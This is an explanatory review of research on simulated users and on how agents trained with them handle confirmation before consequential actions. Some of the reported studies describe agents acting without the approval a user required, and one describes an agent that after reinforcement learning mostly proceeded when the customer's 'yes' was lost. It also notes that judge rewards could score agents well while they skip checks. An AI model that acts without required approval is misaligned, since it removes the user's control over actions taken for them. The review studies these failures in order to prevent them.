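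*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) draws on 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a sample of 374 conversations, a simulator read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. A separate model then classified the real and simulated messages. Among customers who never bought anything, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. In one example, the real customer wrote "Busy", while the simulated customer asked how much the service cost.

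When the agent pressed the customer to commit, which is the situation closest to a confirmation request, real customers resisted in 18.9% of cases and simulated ones in 10.7%. A sales pitch still differs from a request for permission, because the customer usually hasn't asked for the product, whereas the airline customer had asked for the booking change.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. This brought its average resistance close to that of real customers, but it now resisted too much when playing people who went on to buy. A simulator asked for confirmation could likewise match people's overall approval rate and still refuse the wrong requests, like the erratic user who refuses 3% at random.

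Agents also work outside customer service and sales. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between the behavior of 24 simulators and that of real users in coding and writing tasks, which neither τ-bench study covers. In these tasks, a mistaken approval might let an agent delete a file.

### Customers who are happy with a wrong result

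In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored 0. About 36% of conversations scored 0, so in roughly a quarter of all conversations the customer was satisfied but the result was wrong according to the answer key. People also judged 33% of the conversations that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes.

Part of the disagreement must come from the benchmark, whose answer key contains known errors and sometimes rejects a reasonable solution. But some participants probably didn't notice a mistake, and a customer who is content with a wrong exchange afterwards would probably have approved it beforehand. The study doesn't separate the two explanations. Participants could also see traces of the agent's tool calls, an advantage most real customers don't have.

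The researchers may also have removed some careless customers from the sample. They used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which the participant played the part badly or answered the survey thoughtlessly. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. People who say yes without reading are a problem for an experiment, but agents have to deal with them too.

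### What a skipped check does to trust

A user may care about being asked even when the agent gets everything right. In one log from the 30-person trust study by Oh and colleagues, a user wants to approve every review session before it goes into the calendar. On day 2 the agent asks first. On day 4 it adds a session and a reminder without asking, and reports this afterwards. The session is useful and doesn't clash with anything.

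The average fall of 1.86 points after a lapse and the later rise of 1.27 cover two kinds of fault. Some agents acted without the required approval, and others kept asking after the user had told them not to. When the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust ended at 3.43 out of 5, down from 4.43 at the start. Participants rated how appropriately the agent handled approval in its last action at 4.71, so they recognised the improvement even though their trust had not fully recovered.

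In another part of the study, participants chose between an agent that handled approval as the user wished but left something out, and one that did complete work but handled approval wrongly. When the user required approval, participants chose the agent that asked 68.3% of the time, despite its incomplete work. When the user had told the agent to go ahead by itself, they chose the agent that obeyed only 15.0% of the time, and otherwise chose the one that asked needlessly but did better work. This supports penalizing an agent more for skipping a check than for asking an unnecessary question.

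The study provides less evidence about how many unnecessary questions people will tolerate, because its participants were reading about someone else's interruptions. One participant wrote that they stopped trusting an agent after it asked two more times against the user's instructions. Zhou and colleagues did ask people in their survey whether the agent had asked too many questions, but they asked about clarifying questions, not requests for confirmation.

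### Model judges and people

Developers often use a language model to score conversations as well as to play the user. In the τ-bench study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-level scale. It also gave higher ratings than people for whether it would use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

Permission appears to have little effect on how model judges rate their trust in an agent. Oh and colleagues ran 23 combinations of models and agent software in Proactivity-Gym and measured how often each went as far as the user wanted, whether that meant preparing work, proposing it or carrying it out. Claude Opus 5 did so in 52.4% of tasks, and the other models in 39% to 51%. Two model judges nevertheless gave Claude Opus 5 an average trust rating of about 4.25 out of 5. Across all runs, the judges'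 trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with the quality of the agent's work, but only at 0.23 with whether it respected the user's wishes about approval.

The judges and the 30 participants read different conversations, so the study doesn't compare them directly. The judges' ratings also covered qualities such as competence, which an agent can show without asking permission. Still, those ratings differ greatly from people's reaction to a single skipped check.

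Besides skipping checks, the agents often failed to carry out actions the user had delegated. They made no valid attempt in 77% of these cases, and even Claude Opus 5 made none in 46%. Some may have asked for approval they already had, and others may have done nothing. If a developer used the judges' trust ratings as a reward, an agent could get a high score for good work while skipping checks the user wanted or asking for permission the user had already given.

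## Whether habits learned from a simulator carry over to people

An agent that learns to ask, or not to ask, before cancelling a simulated flight takes that habit to real customers. Checking whether the habit still works is expensive, because researchers have to train several agents that differ only in their simulated user and then pay people to talk to each one. Two recent projects did this. Two others tested their trained agents only with more simulated users. None of the four was designed to study confirmation, although one measured it.

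### A phone system that learned from its callers

The same question arose with speech-driven phone systems long before language models. NJFun, an experimental system that told callers about things to do in New Jersey, avoided it by learning directly from people. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Singh, Litman and colleagues first had the system choose at random, at certain points in a call, whether to confirm what it had heard. They used the recorded calls to estimate which choice worked best in each situation, then rebuilt the system to make those choices. The rebuilt system performed measurably better in a test where 21 people did six tasks each.

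The comparison was with a system that chose at random, so it doesn't show whether the learned strategy would beat an expert-designed one. NJFun also used confirmations to check whether it had understood the caller, not to get permission for consequential actions, since it only gave out information.

Learning from live callers is slow, so other researchers turned to simulated ones. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues pointed out in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005) that developers had been using simulated users for a decade but had rarely tested the learned strategies on real ones. Nobody had investigated how well the strategies generalised to people, or knew how much they depended on the choice of simulator.

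### Changing only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this with a modern chat assistant in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. The same two model judges scored each conversation.

All four simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three role-played a user. The simplest had a goal and instructions to act like a user, the second also started from a real user's opening message, and the third added a personality trait, such as impatience. The researchers made the fourth by fine-tuning the model on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

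In the next experiment, 283 recruited participants worked on writing tasks, such as a blog post or a personal statement. Each participant chose a topic and talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns, picking the better reply each time. The assistant trained with the simplest role-played user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained on the role-played user.

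The human study didn't include the two more elaborate role-played users, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning beats them with people. The researchers compared all four on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that the assistant has to continue, and in new conversations with several simulators. The next table gives the win rate against the untrained assistant on WildBench, followed by the judges' average scores out of 100 in the simulated conversations.

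| Assistant trained with | Wins on WildBench | Score with simplest role-played user | Score with fine-tuned user | Score with second fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Simplest role-played user | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-played, real opening | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-played, real opening and personality | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
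| Fine-tuned user | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The second fine-tuned simulated user was trained on conversations from a different period and with different chatbots, and no assistant was trained with it. All four trained assistants look equally good with the simplest role-played user, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would have no reason to prefer one.

The table also shows why testing with a second simulator gives weaker evidence than testing with people. The assistant trained with the simplest role-played user gained 12 points when tested with the fine-tuned user, yet people didn't prefer it to the untrained assistant. The tasks and measures differ, but a gain with unfamiliar simulated users can evidently be too small, or of the wrong kind, for people to notice.

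The choice of simulator mattered more in longer conversations. In tests with the fine-tuned simulated user, the assistant trained with that simulator increased its lead over one trained with a role-playing simulator as the conversation went on. Confirmation requests tend to come late, when the choice of simulator mattered most.

Using a larger model did not improve the role-played user. When Suh and colleagues built the user with a personality from newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistant's win rate on WildBench was 60.0% and 63.3%, about the same as before. With fine-tuned users, the win rate rose from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 75.0% at 32 billion. The researchers suggest that a stronger model role-plays more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger model can learn more human behaviour from fine-tuning.

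These assistants had no tools and could not change anything outside the conversation. The fine-tuned user helped most in open-ended work, by 12.9 points in creative writing, and had no significant benefit in mathematics or coding. Customer service falls in between, since a booking has a correct final state but the agent needs the customer's help to reach it. The study didn't measure how often the assistants asked questions. In the smaller trial by Sun and colleagues, an agent had learned to ask a simulated user mostly easy questions, but it asked real people more hard questions than the untrained model did, so questioning habits don't always carry over to real people.

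### Customers whose words get lost

If realistic users make better training partners, difficult ones might too. Bao and colleagues tested one kind of difficulty with tool-using agents. They split each of the customer's replies into sentences and replaced some at random with a marker for inaudible speech. The customer didn't know what the agent had missed. For example, if a customer gave an order number and asked for a refund to a credit card, the agent might receive only the refund request.

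The researchers trained agents with GRPO while dropping 0%, 20% or 40% of the sentences. They also tried a mixture of the three rates, and a rate that rose gradually from 0% to 40%. They used τ²-bench's retail shop and ToolWOZ, a set of tasks about booking restaurants, hotels and trains. The table shows the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter agent.

| Sentences lost in training | Shop, none lost | Shop, 40% lost | Bookings, none lost | Bookings, 40% lost |
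|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| None | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| Mixture | 51.0% | 43.1% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Rising | 52.9% | 42.2% | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Every agent did worse when customers' replies were missing sentences, and training on such replies didn't reliably help. With 40% of sentences missing, the best agent beat the one trained on complete replies by about two points in the shop and three in the booking tasks. Three training runs with identical settings differed by up to six points, so these gains could be due to chance. Results for a 2-billion-parameter agent were more erratic and also showed no clear benefit.

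Training with lost sentences changed the agents' behaviour. In shop conversations where nothing was lost, customers said 28.7 sentences per conversation to the agent trained with 40% of sentences lost, compared with 19.1 to the agent trained on complete replies, without taking more turns. The agent had apparently learned to get people to say more each time. That is sensible on a bad line, but it makes extra work for customers with a good connection.

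### Why more questions didn't help

The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask the customer to repeat what was lost. Bao and colleagues instructed the agents to do this, and they asked five times as often after a gap. With 40% of sentences lost, the success rate rose by 1.9 points for the untrained agent and fell by 1.2 points for the trained one, but both changes were within the noise.

The researchers tested whether the questions came at the wrong moments by copying 150 booking conversations at a point where a needed detail seemed to be missing, then continuing each copy in several ways. Restoring the lost words raised the average reward by 11 points. A single request to repeat them recovered 41% of that gain, but asking at every gap recovered only 12%, too little to distinguish from zero. Telling the agent which booking details were missing recovered 14%.

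The 41% figure is probably too high for the case it was meant to measure. An audit found labelling errors in 45 of the 150 conversations, and most of those 45 were not missing any required booking detail. In the other 105, one request recovered 25%. Asking a single well-placed question is plausibly better than asking constantly, especially since each question uses one of the agent's 16 turns, but how much better is uncertain.

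The agents also had trouble recognising which details the customer hadn't supplied. When the researchers asked them to list these, they named 62% to 65% of the missing details, but also 53% to 58% of those they had already received. A much larger model named 75% of the missing details and 2% of those it had received. The smaller agents' questions were therefore close to guesswork, although this test used the same faulty labels.

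Rewarding repair questions did not improve success or make repairs more frequent in either version tested. One version gave the agent a bonus of 0.1 for any attempt to recover missing information, and the other gave it only if the question brought back a lost detail. GRPO needs differences in reward between attempts, but the bonus added such a difference in only 6.6% of groups in the first version and 1.9% in the second. In the first version, more than a third of the bonuses also went to routine questions after the customer's opening message.

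A bonus for confirmation requests could fail for the same reason. If the agent asks before cancelling in every attempt in a group, or in none of them, the bonus is the same for all attempts and has no effect on training. The bonus would also need a precise definition of which requests count, or the agent would earn it for routine questions.

### Comparing turns that start from the same point

Bao and colleagues had more success with a different way of assigning credit, which they call state-grouped policy optimisation (STAGPO). Before each action, the agent writes a note, hidden from the customer, listing what the task needs, what is still missing, and what the last few tool calls produced.

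A program reduces the note to a short label. For a restaurant booking, the label might record that the agent is about to book, knows the area, the type of food and the number of people, and has just received search results. It leaves out the actual values, so an attempt with two diners can match one with six. When turns from at least three attempts at the same task have the same label, the method compares what happened after each:

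credit for a turn = advantage of the whole attempt + (γᵏ × R − m) ÷ σ

- R is the attempt's final reward, and k is the number of turns left before it ends
- γ is a discount of 0.95 per turn, so quicker successes count for more
- m is the average of γᵏ × R over the turns with the same label
- σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the task

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, so ordinary GRPO gives +1 to every turn in a success and −1 to every turn in a failure. Three attempts reach the point just described, with the day still unknown. Two ask for the day and finish successfully three and five turns later. The third books without asking and fails. The discounted rewards are 0.86, 0.77 and 0, which average 0.54. The two questions get an extra +0.63 and +0.46, for totals of +1.63 and +1.46, and the premature booking gets an extra −1.09, for a total of −2.09. The method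 identifies the turn where the attempts diverged, which ordinary GRPO can do only by averaging over many conversations.

On the booking tasks, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way at 40% scored 81.5% with equally hard-to-hear customers, compared with 77.2% for GRPO from the same starting point. The smaller agent scored 76.8%, compared with 72.0% for the best GRPO version. On the shop tasks, the larger agent scored 42.7%, compared with 39.2%, but the researchers also gave partial credit for correct database changes there, so the new method may not account for all of the gain.

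Much of the improvement came from better credit assignment rather than from practice with difficult customers. With 40% of sentences lost, the larger agent scored 80.8% after training on complete replies, almost as well as after training on incomplete ones. The smaller agent scored about four points lower when it trained on complete replies. The method also needed a short first stage in which the agent imitated 33 of its own successful conversations. Without that stage, the smaller agent did worse than with GRPO on the booking tasks but better on the shop tasks.

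The shop's labels record the customer's intent, whether the agent has verified the customer's identity, and which fields are missing, but not whether the customer has approved the action. Adding approval to the labels would let the method compare an agent that waits for a "yes" with one that doesn't. But if both agents leave the database in the right state, the method would still rank the one that finishes sooner higher.

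### Realism and difficulty

Training with a realistic user improved the assistant, but training with a difficult one didn't. The realistic user, which Suh and colleagues fine-tuned, was also harder to work with, since the untrained assistant scored about 61 with it and 68 with the simplest role-played user. Their experiment therefore shows that training with one harder user helped, but it doesn't separate the effect of realism from that of difficulty.

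One likely reason the results differ is that the agents were not equally able to prevent communication problems. A person who misunderstands a reply might have understood a clearer one, and a simulator that has learned from people may reproduce some of that. An assistant that trains with it can then earn more reward by writing more clearly. Bao and colleagues removed sentences at random, so their agent could repair the damage or get the customer to say more, but it could not prevent the loss by phrasing its messages better.

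The rewards also differed. The model judges could reward a better exchange directly because they scored how well the assistant served the user over the whole conversation, whereas the shop's reward depended only on the final state of the database. Nobody tested the agents trained with lost sentences on people, who omit and misunderstand things in patterns that random deletion doesn't reproduce.

Random refusals from a simulated user teach the agent nothing about its mistakes, but a refusal because the confirmation request names the wrong flight gives the agent a reason to check the flight and state it clearly. Making the user refuse more often is therefore unlikely to help unless the refusals depend on what the agent proposes.

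### Personas that a program writes

Instead of fine-tuning a simulator, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, searched for better instructions to give it. They started with a short program that writes personas for a given task. A persona changes how the customer talks but not what the customer wants. The search repeats these steps:

1. The program writes several personas for each task, and a simulated customer with each persona talks to an agent.
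2. Software measures 19 features of the customer's messages, such as length, politeness and how often the customer objects.
3. A classifier estimates how human each conversation looks, and a second score measures how much of the range of real customers the personas cover.
4. A language model reads the scores and some of the conversations, then edits the program.

The resulting personas send thoughts in fragments, withhold details until the agent asks twice, or answer only the last thing the agent mentioned. In a blind test, people judged these personas to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator.

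The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of a 31-billion-parameter agent on successful τ²-bench conversations. One copy saw only conversations with the standard customer, and the other saw a mixture that included the new personas. Both copies learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, with the same amount of data and training. Thirty-six people held 239 conversations with the two agents, without knowing which was which.

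| Result with people | Standard customers only | With personas |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Tool calls per conversation | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Turns per conversation | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The drop in unwanted actions is the most interesting result for confirmation, but the study didn't count confirmation requests. The persona-trained agent talked slightly more and used its tools less, which could mean that it checked more often before acting, asked more clarification questions, or wasted fewer look-ups.

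If participants rated every conversation, unwanted actions also occurred in only about 22 conversations with one agent and 13 with the other. By a rough calculation that treats the conversations as independent, the gap in task success could easily be due to chance, and the gap in unwanted actions is borderline statistically significant. When Chopra and colleagues compared the agents task by task, the odds of success doubled, but the odds of an unwanted action fell by 38%, less than the overall rates suggest.

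Participants saw cards that suggested what to say next, usually one cooperative option and one that involved doubting, withholding or pushing back. They wrote their own messages, but the cards may have made them act more like the personas than ordinary customers would.

The search also did little to select for realistic approvals. In the retail tasks, message length and the share of very short messages accounted for about half of the classifier's decision, and none of the 19 features records whether the customer accepts a wrong action. A persona who answers only the last thing mentioned might well say yes to "Shall I go ahead?" without reading the price above it. That would be realistic, but only as a side effect of the persona, and nobody checked how often it happened.

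### A simulator trained for the job

Phan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model, MIMESIS, specifically to play users. They first trained it to predict what people say next, using about 21 million examples. They then trained it on 2,155 conversations in which people had also written down why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies, so that it could produce a private thought before each message. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on a wide range of simulation tasks, including 13 awkward behaviours they had found in those conversations.

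Agents trained with MIMESIS were compared with agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, across eight environments adapted from *UserRL*. Both sets of agents were tested with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The agents trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. The gain ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 as the user to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Training with a small model that had learned from human conversations therefore worked better than training with a far more capable model playing a role, which is consistent with the results on simulator size.

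Another method used the simulator's private thoughts. After each conversation, a separate model used those thoughts and the user's next message to write a short note on what the agent could have done better. Training then reinforced the parts of the agent's reply that were more likely given the note. This raised the average to 31.1. Such a note could be valuable for confirmation if the simulated user privately thought "I didn't read that" before saying yes, because the agent would otherwise see only the approval.

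Phan and colleagues didn't test the trained agents with people. Their nine test users include four other purpose-built simulators, which makes the comparison broader than most. But an agent that improves with unfamiliar simulators may still not please people more.

The 13 behaviours also leave out approving an action without reading it, which is the behaviour that matters most for confirmation. They include judging an answer by an unstated preference (the most common), adding requirements late, refusing to answer clarification questions, and insisting on something the agent has said is impossible. All of them make the agent's job harder. A search for difficult behaviour will tend to miss a user who approves a wrong booking without reading it, because that makes the conversation easier.

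### When the "yes" gets lost

Bao and colleagues' experiment with lost sentences included one direct measurement of confirmation: what the agent did in the shop when the customer's "yes" to a confirmation request was inaudible. The untrained 4-billion-parameter agent asked again in 74% of cases and went ahead in 18%. After reinforcement learning with customers whose words were never lost, it went ahead in 78%.

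The researchers attribute this to the reward, which checks only the final database. In training, an agent that asked about a correct return would nearly always have got a "yes", so the answer rarely changed what it should do next. Going ahead without the answer then looks like a safe guess. GPT-6 Astra behaved similarly in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where it sometimes asked for permission and then acted on an automated reply.

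Training raised this agent's success rate in the shop from 46.7% to 53.9%, but the agent also mostly stopped waiting for an answer it couldn't receive. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have missed that change.

The finding has limits. The researchers don't report how many lost approvals they examined, how often each agent asked for confirmation, or what the agents trained with lost sentences did in the same situation. The last of these would show whether training with missing answers preserves the habit of waiting for approval. The customers were also simulated, and the agent was small by current standards.

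### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how often a simulated user approves or refuses during training and then measured how the agent handles confirmation. The study by Suh and colleagues offers a template, because it kept everything but the simulator the same. A version for confirmation could train copies of one agent with four users:

- one who approves everything
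- one who refuses every wrong action and nothing else
- one who misses 86% of wrong actions, like Anthropic's testers
- one who refuses at random, at the same overall rate as one of the others

Rules like those in Proactivity-Gym could determine what each simulated user approves, so that the four users differed only in those decisions. The experiment would also need at least two rewards. One would be τ-bench's, with which even a careful user might teach the agent little. Another would penalise actions the user hadn't approved.

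The results should include how often the agent asks before consequential actions, how often it asks before harmless look-ups, whether it waits for the answer, and how many tasks it leaves undone. Copying conversations at a chosen point, as Bao and colleagues did, would work well here. A researcher could stop each conversation just after "Shall I cancel it?" and continue separate copies with a yes, a no, a correction or silence. Each user would need several training runs because identical runs differed so much in the booking tasks.

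Testing the agents with people would be the hardest part, because wrong proposals are rare. If one confirmation request in ten is wrong and each conversation contains one request, a study with 239 conversations would give people about 24 chances to catch a mistake, or 12 for each of two agents. Planting mistakes, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, would provide more chances, but people who see too many would soon start reading more carefully than usual.
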